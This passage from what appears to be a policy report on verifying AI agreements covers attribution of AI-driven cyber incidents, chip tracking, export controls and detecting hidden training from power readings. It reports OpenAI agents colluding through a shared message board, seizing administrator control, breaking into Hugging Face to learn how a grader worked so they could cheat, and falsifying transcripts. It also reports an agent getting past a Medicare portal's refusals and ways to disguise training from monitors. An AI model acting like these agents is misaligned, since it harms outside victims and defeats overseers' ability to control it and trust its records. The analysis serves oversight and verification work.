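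Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts, the instructions they typed and Claude's replies, which a victim normally cannot. These records showed that people had directed the campaign and had misled Claude by presenting it as authorised security testing. But in its public report, Anthropic didn't explain what tied those people to China, name the victims, or include the technical traces, such as server addresses, that security firms usually share so that others can search their own networks for them. Several security researchers complained that they could neither confirm the campaign nor judge how much of it the AI had carried out.

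Anthropic had reasons to withhold details, including its customers' privacy and the secrecy of its detection methods, and it said it had informed the affected organisations and the authorities. It also had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells AI tools and recommended them to defenders. By contrast, outsiders could study NotPetya's code because it had infected thousands of computers, and several governments with their own intelligence agencies supported the accusation. Anthropic's account makes GTG-1002's campaign plausible, but establishing a link to the Chinese state requires evidence that outsiders have not seen.

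### How two sets of records identified OpenAI

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company reconstructed what the intruder had done from the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It thought the attacker might have defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or used a model that anyone can download. It did not suggest that a leading AI company had attacked it by accident.

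OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company discovered its role in the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a security alert led them to agents that were misbehaving during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer to complete a task.) On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account with the outside service. These matches connected the two investigations, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

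Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who the attacker was, and OpenAI did not know what its misbehaving agents had done outside the company. If OpenAI had deleted the files or kept quiet about the match, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible. People quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI.

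OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May its agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June an alert led responders to the messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded the store. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders fixed the flaw and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not understood why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

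OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. By matching messages to transcripts, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

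Transcripts of the agents' work changed the explanation of why they attacked Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the company inferred from the logs that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. But the transcripts showed that agents had already worked out how to produce passing answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed that an automated examiner would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this examiner worked. Hugging Face had correctly inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but an outsider could hardly have guessed that the tasks were impossible or that the agents were looking for information about an examiner.

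The records had gaps, which Wijk and colleagues set out in detail:

- Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts as experiments. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious, but a successful one might leave no trace.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators think agents probably did not alter the messages but cannot rule it out.
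- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

An agent's written reasoning also may not show why it acted as it did. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that when hints changed models' answers, the models often didn't mention those hints in their reasoning. In this case the reasoning is more credible because it fits well with what the agents did and what they told one another.

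OpenAI also agreed the questions and dates with the investigators beforehand and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the research model. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important without a note in the text. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when they decided on some of the wording. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that companies should instead give neutral investigators the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

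### The Medicare portal

Australia did not notice an incident involving an OpenAI agent until OpenAI reported it. On 18 June 2026 the agent was researching public spending on medicine and asked for data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusal and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent may also have used three other government websites, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

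According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email came 84 days after the access, 54 of them before OpenAI discovered it and 30 while it investigated. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

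The government was also slow to respond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, says that staff read the email on 11 September, informed the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia did not have to work out who was responsible, because OpenAI identified itself as the operator, but it initially had only OpenAI's account of what the agent had done and why.

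### When nobody gave the order

Tracing a chlorine cylinder to a military helicopter largely establishes intent, because aircrews do not drop chlorine on a town by accident. But tracing an AI agent to the company that runs it does not show that the company intended what the agent did. OpenAI operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it had told each of them to exploit one specified flaw in a test program and warned that other approaches would fail. The requests to attack came from other agents. Many agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task, while at least one judged it malicious and refused.

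OpenAI still made choices that contributed to the attack. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, switched off some safeguards for the test, and restarted the test after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. The law could hold an operator responsible for everything its agents do, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite even if they weren't careless. Or it could hold the operator responsible only for harm it should have foreseen. In that case, the alerts OpenAI received before July would matter more than the identity of the server. Hacking laws fit less well because they usually require that a person intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. Australia is investigating whether the Medicare breach broke the law.

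Establishing that no human ordered an attack would be much harder between rival states. Suppose AI agents running in one country's state laboratory break into another country's power company, and the first government says a test went wrong. If that is true, the agents' instructions and transcripts would support it, but the government holds them and could edit them before handing them over. A government that had ordered the attack could offer the same excuse. The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents would let a government give its explanation quickly, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

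The victim would have to rely on what Rid and Buchanan call operational and strategic evidence. It could ask whether the targets were useful to the other state, whether anyone exploited the stolen material, and whether the warning came before or after the victim's own discovery. A government could make an honest denial more credible by depositing sealed copies of its agents' records with a third party as the records were created, so that it could not rewrite them later. It would have to start before the accident, and the copies would not show whether it also ran agents whose records it did not deposit.

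### Delays and unnoticed incidents

| Incident | Date | Public attribution | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin attack on Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | OPCW team, 8 April 2020 | 1,105 |
| Chlorine attack on Douma | 7 April 2018 | OPCW team, 27 January 2023 | 1,756 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States, 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| GTG-1002 | Detected mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | About 60 |
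| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Australian government, 24 September 2026 | 98 |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | 10 |

The AI cases moved faster mainly because a company had the records and chose to publish a conclusion. OpenAI said that it was responsible, whereas the OPCW team faced a Syrian government that denied everything and shut it out. Part of the Syrian delay arose because the team did not exist when the attacks took place. A state that ran a secret AI programme would behave more like Syria than like OpenAI, so the ten days in the Hugging Face case are a poor guide to how long it would take to investigate one.

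These cases don't show how many incidents go unnoticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its older records. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents misbehaved, such as by inventing results, escaping from a test or defying what users wanted. That number depends on who looked and what they published, and there is no reliable total to compare it with, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted.

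Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents two incomplete searches both missed. Suppose victims report 10 break-ins by AI agents, developers searching their own logs find 20, and five appear on both lists. The developers have found half of the victims' cases. If they have also found half of all cases, the total is about 40, and about 15 are on neither list. This works only if the two searches are independent. Developers look hardest where a victim has already complained, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A developer can also leave an incident off its list if no victim has noticed it.

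## Finding and tracking AI chips in the field

A hidden training run may have no victim to report it, so a verifier has to start by finding the chips and identifying who uses them. Researchers have tested part of this by using public information to search for large data centres. The United States has tested another part since 2022 by trying to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, despite smugglers who want to evade its checks.

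### Searching from outside

Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, keeps a public catalogue of the largest AI data centres. Its researchers find candidate sites in public sources and earlier research, then confirm the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for in the images. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a large one needs cooling towers or chillers that few other buildings of its size have.

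*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's figures to estimate how much a search like this misses. The facilities Epoch has located hold about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown.

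The chips that Epoch has not located may not be hidden, because Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources and cannot demand an address. A government that knew which company owned a chip could ask the company where it was. Chips without a known owner are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further work, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. At the speed assumed for the training-run rule, a million chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. However, a cluster of that size would draw around 1,000 megawatts (MW), as much as a large power station produces, and would be very hard to hide in one place.

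### Why small data centres are hard to find

Smaller data centres need cooling that is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres of three sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU of 2023. The last column is based on the chip speed used earlier.

| Chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
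| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. An array of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because in the United States 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A hundred chips fit into a shipping container and need no unusual cooling.

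The limit of about 10 MW comes from one piece of open research, a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest drawing 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

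A search also has to avoid false leads. If analysts screened a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have 1,000 false leads. The world may have only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Most of those data centres do work other than AI, so correctly identifying one does not establish that it contains AI chips.

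Electricity records can help find data centres, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills do too, and a rival state may control the utilities that hold the records. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the site.

All these limits assume that nobody is hiding the facility. If a state tries to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect sites near the upper end to be difficult to hide. This is their judgement, not a test result, and they describe it as very uncertain.

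### Following chips from the factory

A state could also spread a training run over sites that are each too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, working together as a cluster of 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a state that had decided to break an agreement could easily afford to split the run this way, even if doing so made it 30% more expensive.

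Developers also learn to train models with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. An agreement would have to lower its threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, and the verifier would then have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point where a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Among the proposals they compare, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips, more than 600 times smaller than the smallest clusters satellites can reliably find.

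For these reasons Scher and Thiergart prefer to track each chip from the factory. They count fewer than 20 factories that matter for making AI chips. Other steps are even more concentrated. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Tracking chips would also spare a government from opening every large data centre, including those that run its classified networks, to show that they contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres as a second check.

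Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three problems: bringing newly made chips under control, finding the chips that already exist, and preventing violations at monitored sites. They compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that most effort has gone into monitoring known sites. They conclude that finding existing chips is the part most likely to fail as thresholds drop, because it is the only part that deals with chips in undeclared locations.

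If the parties tracked every new chip, they would need to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would gradually break down, and newer chips would outperform them, but more efficient training would make the missing chips more useful. Which effect would be stronger depends on how much the agreement also slowed research.

Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible to track new chips because governments could, as a last resort, stop production at a handful of factories. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would have to let foreigners monitor the production of its own AI chips, such as Huawei's, which American export records do not cover.

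### Export controls as a trial of tracking

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export rules for AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten checks that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could put in place within about a year.

| Check | What the verifier does | Effectiveness | Access |
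|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data centre and checks serial numbers | High | Invasive |
| Remote video | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Guided video tour | Directs staff who carry a camera | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random returns | Asks the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
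| Reply timing | Estimates a chip's location from how fast it answers | High | Not invasive |
| Customer checks | Looks for hidden owners and banned buyers | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Confirms that exporters made those checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Business comparison | Compares the buyer's declared use with its line of business | Low | Not invasive |
| Cloud audits | Adds up the compute that each customer rented | Medium | Relatively invasive |

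A "high" rating means that Avellar and Grunewald expect even a well-funded buyer linked to a state to have difficulty evading the check. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

Documents are a weak check partly because so many companies handle the chips. Nvidia sells to data centres, server makers and distributors, and the distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. American law holds Nvidia responsible for a reseller's actions only if Nvidia knew the chips were going somewhere forbidden. An exporter may not deliberately avoid finding out, and it must investigate warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the customer's business. But a buyer can forge documents or set up a company with a plausible line of work. Checks for hidden owners depend on the databases they use, and most happen before the sale.

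Inspectors can see the equipment, but they need a reliable list of what should be there. BIS's export records show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many are now in a building. Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald recount that in 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left.

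No court has yet established whether the allegations are true. If they are, a check must involve more than reading labels to deserve its high rating. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people who receive them, test that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A cryptographic reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a serial number on a sticker.

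Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting, but AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors control the connection and ask staff to perform unpredictable tasks. They also draw on the IAEA's practice of leaving cameras in sealed housings. Those cameras monitor nuclear material that should stay in place, but data-centre staff regularly replace broken chips.

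Under a random-return scheme, a national registry would hold the serial number and owner of every exported chip. BIS would pick some chips at random, and their owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff at one American computing centre with 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults, so a few requests would add little work for the owner. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips.

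The method needs few requests to detect a large diversion. Suppose an owner has sent a tenth of its chips abroad and cannot get them back in time. Each random request has a 90% chance of missing the diverted chips, so with 22 requests BIS would detect the diversion about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9^22). If the owner had diverted only one chip in a hundred, BIS would need 229 requests for the same chance of detection. Some honest owners would also fail to produce a chip, for example because it had broken, so BIS would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

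BIS has limited resources for this work. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, about three times what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. But BIS has to police exports of all dual-use products, and Avellar and Grunewald think the money would still fall short. They also describe BIS's technology as outdated. In 2025, Grunewald and Tim Fist noted that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

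Avellar and Grunewald would therefore rely on private auditors accredited by BIS, but no such system exists yet. It would need to avoid a weakness of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If these were all H100-class chips in one cluster, 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and 140,000 could complete it in about three weeks. A verifier with an estimate this uncertain cannot tell whether the missing chips seriously threaten the agreement.

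The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, suggests that a government may delay action for diplomatic reasons even when it has good evidence. The Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

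### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A landmark server, whose location the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

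Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum rather than in fibre, since some signals don't travel through fibre. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

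A slow reply does not show where a chip is. A chip that replies after 30 milliseconds could be 3,000 kilometres away, in southern China, or next door on a congested network. An operator can also delay a reply on purpose. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that a regulator could treat a chip as being in a forbidden location whenever it cannot rule that out. This would remove the benefit of delaying replies, but it would also raise false alarms about honest owners with poor connections. The paper leaves open how to keep such alarms rare.

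More landmark servers make the method more precise, because the chip must lie within the permitted distance of all of them. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented GPUs. Their first attempt used 30 distant landmarks to locate a machine said to be in Sofia. It ruled out nine of 11 false locations, but Reykjavik was one of the two that remained, and it could narrow the machine's location only to roughly the right continent.

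Alpay and Alpay then used measuring devices that volunteers and companies host around the world. For a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, 169 devices replied. They discarded one that reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. For an older chip, the V100, 167 devices gave a result within 270 kilometres. Both tests ruled out all 11 false locations. The B200 result was more precise mainly because the nearest device's reply put that chip within 79 kilometres, compared with 298 for the V100.

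These results show that ordinary internet connections are good enough to locate a cooperative machine, but nobody in the tests tried to mislead the landmarks, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a smuggler. The devices also timed the server's network connection rather than a signed reply from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay link that connection to the GPU by separately measuring the GPU's internal timing, which serves as a fingerprint, and they say their method is not tamper-proof.

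Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version with signed replies for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers and is due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install the software. That works for honest companies that want to track their equipment, but smugglers are unlikely to install it, so it would have to be compulsory to be useful for enforcement.

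The method would cost little at Nvidia's scale. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. But a chip can reply only once someone has installed and connected it, so the method cannot track chips in crates or warehouses. It also conflicts with the practice of keeping sensitive data centres off the internet, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key.

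### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to their chips before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*) on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

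The revised bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, but lets it choose the kind. The options include inspections, company statements and timed replies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law's effect would depend heavily on this choice, because a timed reply provides evidence that the company does not fully control, while a company's statement is only a declaration. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point matches the IAEA's experience, since its Additional Protocol allows visits at 24 hours' notice.

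Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the objection about kill switches but leaves open whether a function that responds to outside servers could give attackers a new way in, which would depend on how well Nvidia built it.

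The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, made a different objection in March 2026, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's work on location software suggests that timed replies are feasible, but not that they would resist a determined smuggler.

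Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also claimed there is "no evidence" of chips being diverted, as the Center for AI Safety notes in its reply to him. The Super Micro charges make this claim hard to defend, although they are still allegations. Nvidia has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions on its sales, and some of the bill's supporters want to limit China's AI industry whether or not the checks work.

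By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill with few changes, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but neither chamber has yet voted on the final package.

### Chips that stay where they should

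Even a perfect record of every chip's location would not show when Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad, which is a common way for them to use those chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggesting that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The chips stay in Malaysia or Singapore, and most of this renting was legal until recently.

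BIS issued a rule to restrict remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' maximum speed, or about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier, 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies well below the size of a leading developer's cluster.

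The rule makes sellers and data centres do much of the checking. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre withholds this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under most arms control treaties, by contrast, a verifier who is refused access still has to prove a violation.

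The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that starts renting them to a restricted customer must get permission first. Operators that were already renting to such customers must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS considers chips sent there more likely to end up somewhere forbidden.

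The United States can impose such terms because foreign data centres want to keep buying American chips. That gives it some of the power over companies that the European Commission has over online platforms. It would have no such power over a Chinese state laboratory that used Chinese chips, so an agreement between the two countries would have to rely on consent instead of commercial pressure.

An auditor can check how much computation a customer has rented by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the number of seconds they ran. For example, 750 H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The auditor can compare the total with the customer's bills, though the cloud provider supplies both. A customer may rent from several providers, each of which sees only part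 of the total, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what to show shoppers and social media users. Applying that exemption requires knowing what the rented chips are doing, which neither their location nor the customer's ownership records can show.

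## Laboratory tests of detecting AI training from power and hardware readings

A chip's power draw changes with the work it does, so a verifier might be able to recognise training without seeing the operator's code or data. Researchers tested this idea in five studies published in 2026. In four, they tried to detect training, and in the fifth, they worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter.

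### Why training leaves a physical trace

During inference, a language model passes text forward through its layers to produce an output. Training starts with the same forward pass. The training software then compares the output with the correct text and runs a backward pass, working back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. It then updates the parameters and repeats the cycle with new text.

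As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Inference runs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text, and that no disguise can remove this difference. But a verifier rarely knows how much text a chip has processed, and a chip that trains on one million tokens uses about as much energy as one that runs inference on three million.

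*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the parameter update did more than anything else to make training stand out. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its current dips briefly. These dips recur regularly because every training step ends with an update.

Inference looks more like training while a model processes the prompt than while it generates the answer. Processing the prompt takes heavy calculation, whereas generating the answer one token at a time depends more on how fast the chip can fetch parameters from memory. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of GPU and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. About 35% fell within the range for training, so a detector has to track how the readings change over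 time.

### Readings from the chip and from outside it

Telemetry is the cheapest source of such readings, because GPUs already report their own power draw, temperature and utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such metrics once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centres. Their 1,404 runs totalled 117 GPU-hours and included training, chatbots, image generation, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulations.

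They then built a classifier from several hundred decision trees, each of which votes on whether half a minute of readings shows training. On runs not used to build it, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the half-minute windows that contained other work. It also worked well on unfamiliar hardware: when Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples used to build the classifier, its accuracy on that model's undisguised work was above 99% every time.

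None of the nine readings reveals a model's parameters or training data, which should make telemetry easier for operators to accept than an inspection of their code. But the readings pass through software on the machine. A cloud provider checking a customer can usually trust them, since the customer does not control that software. An operator that owns the machine could invent readings or replay old ones from when it was complying. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-proof hardware, signed readings and a protected monitoring program will prevent this. They did not test that assumption, so their 98.2% result applies only if someone solves the hardware security problem.

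Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the cables supplying power to one H200, a data-centre GPU. The probe picks up the magnetic field around the cables, so the measurement doesn't depend on the chip's software. It took about ten million readings a second, in five-second recordings. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI.

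The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one in every 256 of the probe's readings, so a verifier could probably use a slower, cheaper sensor.

The inference workloads in these recordings only read prompts and never generated answers. That made the test harder in one way, because reading prompts resembles training, but it left out much of what a commercial data centre does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later analysed the same recordings with a slightly different set of measurements and reached 91% accuracy instead of 97%. Both results are far better than guessing, but the exact figure depends on how the analyst processes the signal.

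Someone has to enter the building to install an external sensor, protect it from tampering and keep it working, and a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips. But a sensor can also record power use that telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and found that the chip's reported power closely tracked the power from the wall during ordinary work. In some disguised runs, the plug recorded extra power drawn by the rest of the computer, which the chip's telemetry did not include.

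### When the operator disguises the work

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also designed disguises that made training look like something else, then rebuilt the classifier with examples of those disguises. They ended with 20 families of disguise, and the final classifier caught every family it had examples of. To simulate disguises that a verifier had not foreseen, they removed one family at a time from the examples and tested the classifier on that family. Detection averaged 92% in these tests.

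Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. The lowest rate, 43%, was for a family from the last round, when the attacker could study the previous version of the classifier. The other family from that round was detected 87% of the time, and one from the first round only 59%. Disguises that used several GPUs at once were detected more than 99% of the time. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but no machine in the experiment had more than eight GPUs, and a frontier run connects thousands.

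Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the one left out, it detected training in at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four disguises, and in between 48% and 88% for the hardest. They then added a rule that checks a recording for the brief dip that a parameter update leaves, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

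The added rule is weaker evidence about unknown disguises, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing which disguise had worked. They set its sensitivity to cause no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back. In both studies, the verifier also adapted last. A real operator could wait until the verifier had installed its detector before using a new disguise, and would not send the verifier examples of it.

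Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At those speeds, a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326. An operator in a race might not accept the longer delay, but the shorter one might matter little to an operator with idle chips.

### Recognising permitted work instead of training

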